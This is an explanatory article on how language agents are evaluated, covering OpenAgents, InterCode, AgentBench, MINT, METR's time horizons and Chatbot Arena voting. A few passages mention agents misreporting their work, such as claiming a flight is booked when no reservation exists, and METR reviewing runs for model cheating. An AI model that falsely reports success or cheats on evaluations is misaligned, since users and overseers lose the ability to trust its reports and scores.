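# Testing language agents: fixed benchmarks, public arenas and measurement in live use

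## Language agents and how they are tested

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools in repeated steps and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. The model is the same kind of program that runs a chatbot, which takes in text and produces text. In an agent, the software around the model sends some of its output as commands to a terminal, a database or a web browser and returns the results to it. People use language agents to write and repair code, look things up, fill in forms and analyse files.

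Testing a chatbot requires judging its answers, while testing an agent also requires judging what it did, such as whether the file exists, the order went through or the right rows were removed from the database. Researchers disagree about how to do this. An early statement of the disagreement came from Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who had just put three agents online for anyone to use. Their paper, *OpenAgents*, describes an open-source platform built mainly at the University of Hong Kong and criticizes the benchmarks of the day (standard sets of test tasks) for leaving out much of what the team had run into.

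### One task from start to finish

A user might upload a table of last year's sales and ask for a chart of the monthly totals. OpenAgents had a Data Agent for jobs like this, a Plugins Agent that could call more than 200 outside services, and a Web Agent that controlled the user's Chrome browser. Going by its published prompts, the Data Agent would handle the request roughly as follows.

The platform stores the file under its name, and a profiling tool automatically collects basic facts about the table. A model usually cannot take in a table with many thousands of rows, so the platform turns part of it, such as the first few rows, into text. This text, the request, the conversation so far and a list of tools make up the observation that the model receives.

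In the decision step, the model either replies directly or writes a short explanation followed by exactly one tool call, a small block of structured text containing the tool's name and an instruction in ordinary language. The prompt forbids code in the instruction, in capital letters. The tool has its own language model, which writes the code. In the action step, the platform reads the block and starts the Python tool, which writes a few lines of code to add up the sales by month and draw the chart. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where faulty code can do little harm.

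The feedback might be a chart, or an error message because the date column holds text. It goes back to the model with an instruction to check whether it answers the request. If it does not, the model may call more tools, with a limit of three rounds. The model then replies. The user, who can already see the chart, may ask for bars instead of lines, which starts the process again.

An agent's harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory and runs its actions. The trace is the full record of a session, including messages, actions, tool outputs and errors. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests a model and a harness together. It also separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has booked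 a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Likewise, the Data Agent can say it has charted monthly totals when the chart leaves out December.

### The formal description

Xie and colleagues describe a language agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Their version has six parts, written (H, S, A, O, T, R).

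| Part | Meaning | In the sales task |
|---|---|---|
| H | natural language, including the dialogue history | the request and everything user and agent have written since |
| S | the possible states of the environment | the uploaded file, the contents of the sandbox, the chart once it exists |
| A | the possible actions | the tool calls that the harness accepts |
| O | the possible observations | the rows on display, the code's output, error messages |
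| T: S × A → S | the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action | running the plotting code turns a sandbox without a chart into one with a chart |
| R: S × A → [0, 1] | the reward, a number from 0 to 1 | 1 for the right chart, 0 for none, perhaps 0.5 for one with months missing |

At step *t* the agent takes the dialogue history and produces an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. If the action belongs to A, the environment moves from state *s<sub>t</sub>* to *s<sub>t+1</sub>* = T(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*), and the agent gets an observation *o<sub>t+1</sub>*. The loop repeats until the agent produces a stop marker. The agent sees only the observations, never the state itself. For example, it sees the first rows of the sales table, but won't see a misplaced decimal point in row 40,000 unless it looks for errors there.

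T, as written, allows exactly one next state for each state and action. This is nearly true in a sandbox, where the same code run on the same file should draw the same chart. On the open internet, it is true only if the state includes things testers cannot see or reset, such as whether a company's server is up.

The formula also doesn't specify where the value of the reward R comes from. Xie and colleagues remark that most language agents of 2023 needed no training, so their builders often ignored rewards. But a tester needs some stand-in for R to produce a score.

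In a benchmark, the task writer supplies the reward, usually through a program called a grader. For the sales table, the grader could read the plotted values and compare them with twelve totals calculated beforehand. This is an execution-based check, which runs the agent's work or inspects the resulting state instead of comparing the wording of the reply with a reference answer.

In live use nobody has the twelve totals in advance, because the user is asking the agent to find them. The reward then has to come from the user's reactions or from the environment. Arena, an organisation that publishes rankings of AI systems, collects both kinds of signal for its ranking of agents, including approval buttons and complaints from users and failed commands from the environment. Anthropic's guide lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" as an advantage of live monitoring, and says as a drawback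 that it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both are correct, because live sessions show what agents do for people but don't include correct answers to grade them against.

### Controlled and wild

A controlled environment is a setting, such as a sandboxed computer or a copied website, that the tester can reset to the same state for every test. Pre-collected data are tasks and reference answers that the tester gathers before the test and uses for every agent. Testers usually use the two together. For example, a benchmark might contain a hundred sales tables, each with a reference chart, and start each agent in the same clean sandbox.

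Xie and colleagues compare their platform, OpenAgents, with ten others in a table that labels systems "Controlled" if they set up deterministic environments ahead of time and "Wild" if they let the agent act in the open-ended real world. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter, two popular open-source agents of 2023, get the "Wild" label. OpenAgents and the paid version of ChatGPT get both. Both labels suit OpenAgents because its Data Agent ran code in a sandbox and its Web Agent clicked through live websites.

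These labels describe only the environment. Most people in the field now use "in the wild" to mean that the users are real too, with their own requests and files, and that the tester does not control the services. Some tests meet only one of these conditions. A benchmark may send prewritten tasks to real online services, which Xie and colleagues call semi-real. On a public chatbot site, real people ask real questions but, in the site's basic form, the chatbot has nothing to act on.

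### The argument of October 2023

*OpenAgents* criticizes existing agent benchmarks in one paragraph near its end. InterCode, AgentBench and MINT, all released earlier that year, test agents on pre-collected data in controlled environments. Xie and colleagues call such tests crucial, but think they often miss "the dynamic challenges encountered in real-world scenarios". They credit a platform called "Vicuna Arena" with taking the lead in testing chatbots in live use. They say the field still needs better metrics for agents, especially ones that "tie language understanding with grounding in real-world contexts".

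Grounding here means the link between words and the files, facts, screen elements or events that the words refer to or are meant to change. In the sales task, the agent has to connect "monthly totals" to the right column and dates. If it adds up the discount column and describes the result in perfect English, it has in some sense understood the language but failed at grounding. A metric based only on the English will miss this failure, as will one based only on whether the code ran without an error.

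The citation for "Vicuna Arena" leads to Chatbot Arena, the platform described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), and not to a separate site of that name. Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The names are easy to confuse because LMSYS, the research collective behind the platform, had also made a chatbot called Vicuna, which came first in the opening ranking, published in May 2023 in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). There was also a separate "Vicuna Evaluation", in which the model GPT-4 both wrote the questions and graded the answers. Chatbot Arena moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and has been called Arena since January 2026.

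The paragraph offers little support for its argument and includes no measurement of how far benchmark scores and live performance differ. Xie and colleagues support the argument elsewhere in the paper by describing what happened to their own agents.

### What went wrong online

Research on tool use had mostly assumed that a tool responds when called, but the OpenAgents team had to plan for outside services that crashed. They set a maximum waiting time for each remote call, sorted the errors by type, and had to decide when to retry and when to give up. On the web, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out) appeared without warning, and adverts changed the layout of pages that otherwise stayed the same. In terms of the formal description, the same action taken from what looked like the same state led to different next states.

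Some users also stopped the agent halfway through its reply because they disliked what they saw appearing on the screen. A benchmark with a fixed instruction and a fixed answer cannot include a user who changes course partway through.

Xie and colleagues also found that highly accurate methods could still make a bad product because they replied too slowly. They responded by streaming the output, which shows the words as the model produces them. Streaming is simple for a chatbot but harder for an agent, because part of the output is meant for the user and part is a tool call, and the software has to tell them apart character by character. It makes the wait more bearable but does not shorten the job. Two years later, *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reported that agents operating a computer by mouse and keyboard could need tens of minutes for tasks that take a human expert a couple of minutes. The reward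 function above does not account for time, so unless the tester adds a measure of it, a correct chart after twenty minutes gets the same reward as a correct chart after ten seconds.

They also often could not tell whether the model or their own software had failed, and this last difficulty on their list does the most damage to any score. In one of their examples, a user tries to download a file that a plugin has generated, but the platform does not support the download. The user sees a failure, though the agent may have done its part. A model's failure could also look like a software fault. The instructions in the prompts ran to several hundred tokens (word fragments), and weaker models lost track of the required output format, so the web page displayed the reply badly or never got a complete one. Fixed benchmarks also have this problem. *WildClawBench* (2026), a set of 60 long tasks on which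 the best of 19 models scored 62.2%, found results highly sensitive to the choice of harness. But a tester with fixed tasks can at least run one model in two harnesses on identical work and compare the results.

Xie and colleagues also meant the platform to serve as a testing ground, so it recorded traces and user feedback. In the conference version of the paper, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) counted 7,832 registered users, about 10,000 conversations and 56,000 messages. The average conversation had 5.6 turns and 1.95 tool uses, including the automatic profiling of uploaded files. About 35% of conversations ended within two turns. The platform had the real users and real files that benchmarks lacked, but it had no R, and the published statistics include no success rate. The counts therefore don't show whether the users in those short conversations got their chart at once or gave up.

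### How the complaint has aged

Nearly three years later, *AgentGym2* (2026) makes almost the same point, that most benchmarks still test agents in simplified, idealised settings. Its own tasks include noisy and incomplete information and tools that the agent must discover for itself, and even GPT-5 and the Gemini models of the time struggled with them. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) examines which parts of the formal description differ between testing and use. One such difference is in the observations. Standard tests of tool use assume that requests come mostly in English. When a user writes in Chinese, Hindi or Igbo, the agent may pick the right tool but fill in a value in the user's language where the tool accepts only English, and error rates rise significantly.

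Yet *AgentGym2* is itself a benchmark, and so is the test in *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), which simulates the awkward behaviour of real online services inside a fixed suite of functions. Designers can therefore build much of what surprised the OpenAgents team into a controlled environment once somebody has seen it happen. They can, for example, make a server crash at a set time and in the same way for every agent. This weakens the 2023 argument insofar as it claims that controlled tests must leave such trouble out. But designers can script only the trouble they know about, and they still have to guess what people will ask for.

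The Hong Kong group has since worked on both fixed benchmarks and public arenas. In April 2024 its XLANG Lab released OSWorld, a controlled environment for agents that operate a computer, and the lab presented a revised version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Several members of the group also joined founders of Chatbot Arena to build a site for comparing such agents head-to-head. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Computer Agent Arena* that static benchmarks "diverge substantially" from user-driven evaluation.

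Three positions have emerged on how to test language agents. Defenders of fixed environments want tests that anyone can reset and repeat, with a known right answer for every task. Supporters of public voting want people to bring their own questions and choose between two systems without knowing which is which. Supporters of the third position want scores to come from live work, as in the Agent Arena ranking that Arena launched in June 2026. Users give agents real tasks, and the ranking uses what they approve, what they complain about and which commands fail.

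## The case for fixed test environments: InterCode, AgentBench and MINT

If one laboratory reports that its agent answered 70% of its database questions and another reports 60%, the comparison means little unless both agents had the same questions, databases and grader. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) complained that research on code-writing models lacked such a shared setup. Each team used its own compilers, feedback and assumptions about human help, so nobody could easily tell whose method worked better.

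These benchmarks keep everything constant except the agent. Every agent gets the same task in the same starting state, and a program checks the result. Anyone with the files can repeat the test. When an agent fails, researchers can read the trace, change one thing and run the task again. As long as the tasks stay the same, they can also compare this year's scores with scores from three years ago. Live sessions can't be repeated this way, because the request, the files and the websites have usually changed by the time a second agent runs.

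*OpenAgents* criticized the benchmarks InterCode, AgentBench and MINT as a group. All three follow this plan, but they test different abilities.

### InterCode: letting the agent run its code

Most coding benchmarks before 2023 gave a model an instruction and graded the first code it wrote, so one typo could make an otherwise good answer fail. InterCode lets the agent run its code, read the output and try again. The code runs in a sandbox built with Docker, a program that sets up the same system on any machine from written instructions. InterCode restores the original files before each new task in Bash, the command language of Linux terminals.

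The tasks come from older datasets. Yang and colleagues took the Bash tasks from NL2Bash, a collection of English instructions paired with commands. The team chose 1,000 of the more complicated commands and discarded the ones its system couldn't run. Because the original instructions didn't refer to actual files, the team also rewrote vague ones to name real files and folders. This left 200 tasks, most of them tied to one of three purpose-built file systems. For SQL, the database query language, the team used 1,034 questions about 20 databases from the Spider dataset. The 117 Python tasks are short programming exercises from the MBPP dataset.

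Each Bash and SQL task comes with a reference command that produces the right result. To check the grader, the team submitted these commands as if an agent had written them and confirmed that they earned full marks.

The reward always lies between 0 and 1, but each language has its own formula. For Bash it is

R = 0.34 × *sim* + 0.33 × (1 − erf(*m*)) + 0.33 × *c*

Here *sim* measures how similar the words of the agent's last output are to those of the reference output. The number *m* counts the file changes that the agent missed or made needlessly, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *m* grows. Of the files that both the agent and the reference command changed, *c* is the share that the agent changed correctly, or 1 if they changed none in common. Yang and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily.

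An agent that prints the right answer but leaves one stray file behind scores 0.34 + 0.05 + 0.33 = 0.72. A second stray file lowers the score by only another 0.05, because erf is already close to 1.

For SQL, the grader compares the list of records that the agent's query returned, A, with the reference list, G:

R = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G| × (τ + 1) / 2

The fraction is the number of records the lists share divided by the number of distinct records across both. Kendall's τ measures whether the shared records are in the same order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Suppose a query for twelve monthly sales totals returns eleven correct totals and a wrong one for December. The lists share 11 of 13 distinct records, so the reward is 0.85. Twelve correct totals in reverse order get a reward of 0, even if the user would not have noticed the order.

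For Python, the reward is simply the share of unit tests (small programs that check a function's output) that the agent's code passes.

### One Bash episode

Yang and colleagues print part of a trace in which GPT-3.5 gets the oddly worded instruction to "count md5sum" of all the Python files in a folder and its subfolders. The md5sum program turns a file into a checksum, a code of 32 characters that changes if the file does. The reference command computes a checksum for each file, sorts the list and then computes one checksum for the whole list.

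GPT-3.5 treats "count" literally, and its first command lists the checksums, counts the lines and prints 4. Neither the agent nor the reference command has changed any files, so *m* is 0 and *c* is 1 by default, and these two terms give 0.66. The output "4" has no word in common with the reference checksum, so it adds nothing to the reward. An agent can therefore get about two thirds of the full reward on a question like this by printing an unrelated answer and leaving the files unchanged, which is a good reason not to report average rewards. InterCode's main metric is the success rate, which counts only tasks with a reward of exactly 1.

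The second command counts the lines in another way and prints 4 again. The third prints the checksum of a single file. Both leave the reward at 0.66. With the fourth command, GPT-3.5 sorts the checksums and computes one for the whole list, as the reference does. A match would add the missing 0.34 and end the episode. Instead, the episode continues to the limit of ten turns, and the paper records it as a failure with reward 0.

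But the fourth output looks right. An md5 checksum has 32 characters, but the printed reference has only 29, which match the last 29 of the agent's 32. Either the paper has a misprint or the grader had a bad reference (the section on errors in benchmarks covers faulty graders). A reader can spot this years later because the paper prints the instruction, the commands and the expected answer.

### How much interaction helped

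Yang and colleagues compared a single attempt with a setting called Try Again, which gives the agent up to ten turns. GPT-4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 73.7% on SQL and from 34.0% to 48.5% on Bash.

The SQL figure overstates how much interaction helped the model correct its mistakes. In the single attempt, the model had to write a query without knowing the table and column names, so it made them up. InterCode then repeated the test with a description of the tables in the prompt. GPT-3.5's single-attempt score rose from 10.5% to 67.9%, and with ten turns it reached 72.8%. The gain from interaction shrank from about 37 points to 5, which suggests that most of the original gain came from looking things up. Looking things up is a real skill for an agent, but it is different from correcting mistakes, and only a test that can be rerun with a single change could have separated the two.

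Try Again also ends the episode as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the agent never has to recognize that it has finished. Agents in real use seldom have a grader that does this for them. Under ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought before each action, the agent decides when to submit. GPT-3.5 did better with ReAct than with Try Again on SQL (58.7% against 47.3%) but much worse on Bash (20.5% against 46.5%). The prompts differ in other ways too, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole drop.

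InterCode measures whether an agent can use the output of its own commands to reach a known result. It fixes the instruction, the files or database, the reference answer and the number of turns, and there is no user after the first message. Yang and colleagues tried 15 of the SQL tasks themselves and solved 13.

### AgentBench: eight environments and one score

InterCode covers only programming. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same model can also shop, play games and solve puzzles. It compares 27 models in eight environments, some new and some adapted from earlier work.

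| Environment | What the agent has to do | Measure | Average of the 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | answer questions and change files through a Linux terminal | success rate | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.9 |
| Database | answer questions and manage data with SQL | success rate | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge graph | find answers in a huge web of linked facts, seeing only part of it at a time | F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.2 |
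| Card game | beat a simple computer opponent in a battle between teams of fish | win rate | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.2 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | work out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | share of the plot recovered | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| Household | carry out chores such as putting a pan on a table, in a simulation made of text | success rate | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 |
| Web shopping | find and choose a suitable product in a simulated shop | reward for the choice | 30.7 | 61.1 | 2.0 |
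| Web browsing | click, select and type on pages from many kinds of site | share of correct steps | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.5 |

A plain average of these scores would mostly reflect web shopping, where even poor agents pick up marks. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average of all 27 models in that environment and then take the mean of the eight results:

Overall score = (1/8) × Σ (model's score in environment *i* ÷ average score in environment *i*)

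The last column of the table averages 4.01 for GPT-4, which is its published overall score. A model that matched the average on every task would score 1. AgentBench keeps the 2023 averages as permanent weights, so later models are scored on the same scale.

The method solves the shopping problem but gives the puzzles a very large weight. The average puzzle score was only 3.5, so one extra point on the puzzles raises the overall score as much as almost nine extra points in web shopping. A perfect agent would get about 10.1 overall, and more than a third of that would come from puzzles. This weighting depends on which tasks the models of 2023 happened to score poorly on, and few people would choose it if asked what they wanted from an agent.

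GPT-4's lead doesn't depend on how the environments are weighted, as it came first in six of the eight. The gap between commercial models and open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, doesn't depend on the weighting either. Commercial models averaged 2.15 and open models 0.51. The best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96, far behind GPT-3.5's 2.32, though people were claiming at the time that some open models had caught up with it. The comparison is a little unfair to open models, since Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test any with more than 70 billion parameters.

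### Why the agents failed

AgentBench records how each run ended, so failures can be sorted by type. On the puzzle tasks, 82.5% of runs hit the turn limit or got stuck in repetition, as did 67.9% on the knowledge graph tasks. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making over many turns.

Runs in other environments often failed for more basic reasons. In the household simulation, 64.1% ended because the agent chose an action that wasn't on the permitted list. In the database environment, 53.3% ended because the reply was in the wrong format. The database grader was strict and allowed no retries, so some models that could have written a decent query probably lost marks for punctuation. Whether that should count against them depends on how the agent will be used. A program that passes an agent's output to a real database will be just as strict, but most harnesses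 let the model try again after an error.

AgentBench measures how well a model performs in very different environments. It fixes the tasks, the scoring weights and the prompt style, and sets the model to always pick its most likely next word. Liu and colleagues published 269 problems with answers for development, but withheld the answers to another 1,091 test problems to make them harder to leak into training data.

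### MINT: adding a user who replies

Neither InterCode nor AgentBench has a user who comments on the work. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a serious omission. Of 94,000 ChatGPT conversations shared online, about 73% had more than one turn.

The MINT team, based mainly at the University of Illinois, began with eight existing datasets containing 29,307 problems in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and household tasks. Most were designed for a single answer, and many were too easy to need a conversation. The team removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, which an agent could guess on a second try. It then ran GPT-3.5 on the rest and dropped every problem that the model finished within two turns. It drew a sample of 586 from the remaining problems, keeping the original proportion of right to wrong results. Testing one model on the sample,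 with feedback, cost about $100.

In each turn, the model can either run Python code or propose a solution. It has at most five turns and two proposals. In the basic setting the user is "lazy" and replies to a wrong first proposal only by saying that it is wrong. The team ran the whole test separately with limits of one, two, three, four and five turns, and called the resulting success rates SR<sub>1</sub> to SR<sub>5</sub>. The gain per turn is the slope of the straight line that best fits these five points, which works out as

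Gain per turn = (2 × SR<sub>5</sub> + SR<sub>4</sub> − SR<sub>2</sub> − 2 × SR<sub>1</sub>) / 10

GPT-3.5 went from 2.7% with one turn to 36.2% with five, a gain of 8.2 points per turn and the largest of any model. Gains across models ranged from roughly 1 to 8 points per turn. But GPT-3.5 was also used to remove easy problems from the test. Removing the problems it could solve quickly probably lowered its early scores and increased its gain per turn.

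A straight line doesn't always describe the scores well either. The basic version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 1.9%, 19.4%, 24.6%, 26.4% and 26.4% with one to five turns. The fitted slope is 5.6 points per turn, but most of the improvement came with the second turn and none with the fifth.

The results show that a model that does better with one turn can do worse with several. With one turn, Claude 2 solved 26.4% of the problems and the smaller Claude Instant solved 12.1%. With five turns, Claude Instant solved 45.9% and Claude 2 solved 39.9%.

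### A simulated user played by GPT-4

In MINT's other setting, GPT-4 plays a more helpful user, something like a patient teacher, and comments on the model's work along the way. The gain from feedback is

Δ<sub>feedback</sub> = SR<sub>5</sub><sup>feedback</sup> − SR<sub>5</sub>

The gain from comments is the success rate with five turns and comments minus the success rate with five turns and no comments. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 36.2% to 51.4%, a gain of 15.2 points. The other models gained between 1.7 and 17.2 points, except GPT-4, which lost 0.7 points when it commented on its own work.

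Human testers would have been slower and less consistent. Wang and colleagues estimate that a person needs 96 seconds to write feedback for one turn. They also checked whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute. Human judges rated 91.2% of its comments at least as helpful as those written by people. GPT-3.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time after one turn of feedback from GPT-4 and 32.7% of the time after one turn of human feedback.

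That is decent evidence that GPT-4 can replace a helpful person who understands the problem, but little evidence that it can replace users like those of OpenAgents who stopped the agent halfway through. The simulated user never abandons a task or changes its request, which is part of what makes the test repeatable.

MINT measures how much a model gains from using tools and from natural-language feedback. It uses a fixed set of problems, fixed limits on turns and proposed solutions, and the same model to simulate the user.

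### Did instruction tuning make agents worse?

MINT's most surprising result is that, in most comparisons, training a language model to be an assistant lowered its score in conversation. A basic language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) or on human judgments of its replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF). Instruction tuning lowered CodeLlama-34B's score from 28.2% to 17.1%, and RLHF lowered the largest Llama 2's from 26.4% to 17.9%. Comments from the simulated user did not close the gap.

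The Llama model's drop after RLHF came almost entirely from the household simulation, where its score fell from 59.0% to 21.6%. Household tasks make up 134 of the 586 problems, so this fall alone takes about 8.6 points off the total. The model's score rose slightly on reasoning, from 18.7% to 20.2%, and fell somewhat on code, from 12.5% to 8.8%.

CodeLlama's case is different because its tuned version ignored the instruction on how to mark its code and used a marker from its own training data in every programming task. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that RLHF generally harms performance. Their results suggest, more narrowly, that the tuning of 2023 could leave a model with habits that didn't fit a new harness.

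The 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, whose training data included conversations with many turns, was one notable exception. But two careful benchmarks can rank the same models differently, as they do with the larger Vicuna. In AgentBench, Vicuna-13B scores 0.93 and the chat version of Llama-2-13B scores 0.77, and Liu and colleagues conclude that high-quality training conversations help. In MINT, Vicuna-13B scores 8.4% and the same Llama model scores 11.9%.

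Both results have traceable causes. Vicuna tended to put a stray backslash before every underscore, which breaks Python code. Wang and colleagues found the same error in at least 15% of the conversations in a dataset of the kind Vicuna was trained on. Vicuna's lead in AgentBench comes from the heavily weighted puzzles, where it recovered 8% of the plots and Llama recovered none. Llama scores higher if the puzzles are excluded.

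A repeatable score doesn't establish a general fact about a model, because it can depend on a backslash or a weighting formula. The defence of fixed tests is that outsiders can discover this dependence from the published tables and files.

### The benchmarks that followed

The 2023 scores are out of date. Claude 2, which ranked second to GPT-4 in AgentBench, scored 0% in web browsing. In early 2026 its successor Claude Opus 4.6 could solve software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Testers now use harder tasks to measure the strongest models, but AgentBench's environments are still used for research. For example, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses them to study what agents learn from training on recorded sessions.

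SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and checks whether the agent's fix passes the project's tests. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, and OSWorld tests them on a full desktop computer. In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's rules, and the grader then checks the company's database. Terminal-Bench gives agents longer tasks on the command line. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena and AgentBench among the widely used benchmarks.

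These benchmarks all keep InterCode's central idea, a resettable environment and a check on the result, but make the task larger or more lifelike. They were also hard at first, and the best agent in the original WebArena experiments, built on GPT-4, completed only 10.59% of the tasks, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). Builders can still design hard tests, such as *WildClawBench*, on which even the best model scored well below full marks.

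But new benchmarks that each use their own scale don't show how fast agents are improving, because a rise from 10% to 60% on one test can't be added to a rise from 20% to 70% on the next. Measuring progress across benchmarks requires a common unit for their tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

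Most of the times come from professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity whom METR paid to do the tasks as fast as they could. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then gets six tries at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. In its simplest form the curve is

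*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

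METR's record of time horizons goes back to models from 2019. The horizon doubled about every seven months from then until 2025, and was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by the beginning of 2026, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the record in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

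Live use probably couldn't produce such a record. People give better agents harder work, so users might complain as often in 2026 as in 2023 even if the agents had improved greatly. To compare an old model and a new one on the same scale, a tester needs tasks whose difficulty hasn't changed.

In practice the tasks have to change as models become able to solve most of them. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the suite in use in early 2026 had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, the twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

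Adding long tasks takes a lot of expert time. Having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. Results from each new suite also have to be linked to those from the old one. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old estimates for the long-run trend. The doubling time stayed at 196 days.

Outside checks suggest that the speed of progress is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons rose by 28% to 47% once failed human attempts counted. The analysis could not rule out a bias in the doubling time from METR possibly assigning stronger people to the harder tasks.

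Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the use of human completion time as a unit of AI ability. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were barely easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart shows that the horizon, measured in human time, doubles at a steady rate, which is not quite the same as ability improving at a steady rate.

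The tasks also have to be ones that a program can grade, and METR's November update included some that were not. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. No reference answer exists for a useful evaluation, so METR had to ask people to judge the results.

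## The case for public voting: how Chatbot Arena ranks models

Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a wedding speech or a plan for a week in Lisbon, has no reference answer that a program could check against. Chatbot Arena instead ranks models using millions of visitors' choices between two answers.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, make the case for it in *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference*. Fixed questions can leak into training data (contamination), so a model may score well from memory. They also tend to be closed, and for many complex tasks nobody can write down a definitive answer. Visitors to the site bring new questions every day and know what they wanted from the answers. In a conference slide, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

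Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise, but developers can still prepare for it. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, said in 2025 that around 70% of prompts each month were fresh and concluded that no model could prepare for the test. But nearly a third of the prompts are not fresh, and a developer can learn what kind of answer voters like without seeing the questions in advance.

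Exams also appear to miss something users care about. Zheng and colleagues further trained the basic language model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, but GPT-4's rating of its answers to open-ended questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. In one of their examples, a user asks for three examples of how the central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. The larger LLaMA-13B offers "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while its trained version, Vicuna-13B, explains the effects on loans, prices and jobs.

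Zheng and colleagues say that training on such a small set of conversations mostly teaches the model a style. This finding supports the founders' case, because the style made the model far more useful. It is also the main reason to distrust votes, because a model could learn the style and still give wrong answers.

### One battle

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, such as a polite email asking a landlord to repair the boiler. The site suggests no prompts. It picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or keep talking to both models until one seems better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then draws two new models, even if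 the visitor stays in the same chat.

Votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor didn't know which models they were comparing. A response can reveal the model by mentioning its name or maker, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't count.

The founders asked voters to compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because they couldn't expect many thousands of strangers to use the same marking scheme. Comparisons also remain useful when voters become harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues they have, because those voters can still tell which of two emails is better.

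Battles are usually short. In the data up to January 2024, they averaged 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens and replies of about 269. English made up 77% of the conversations, and Chinese, the next most common language, made up 5%.

### Which models meet

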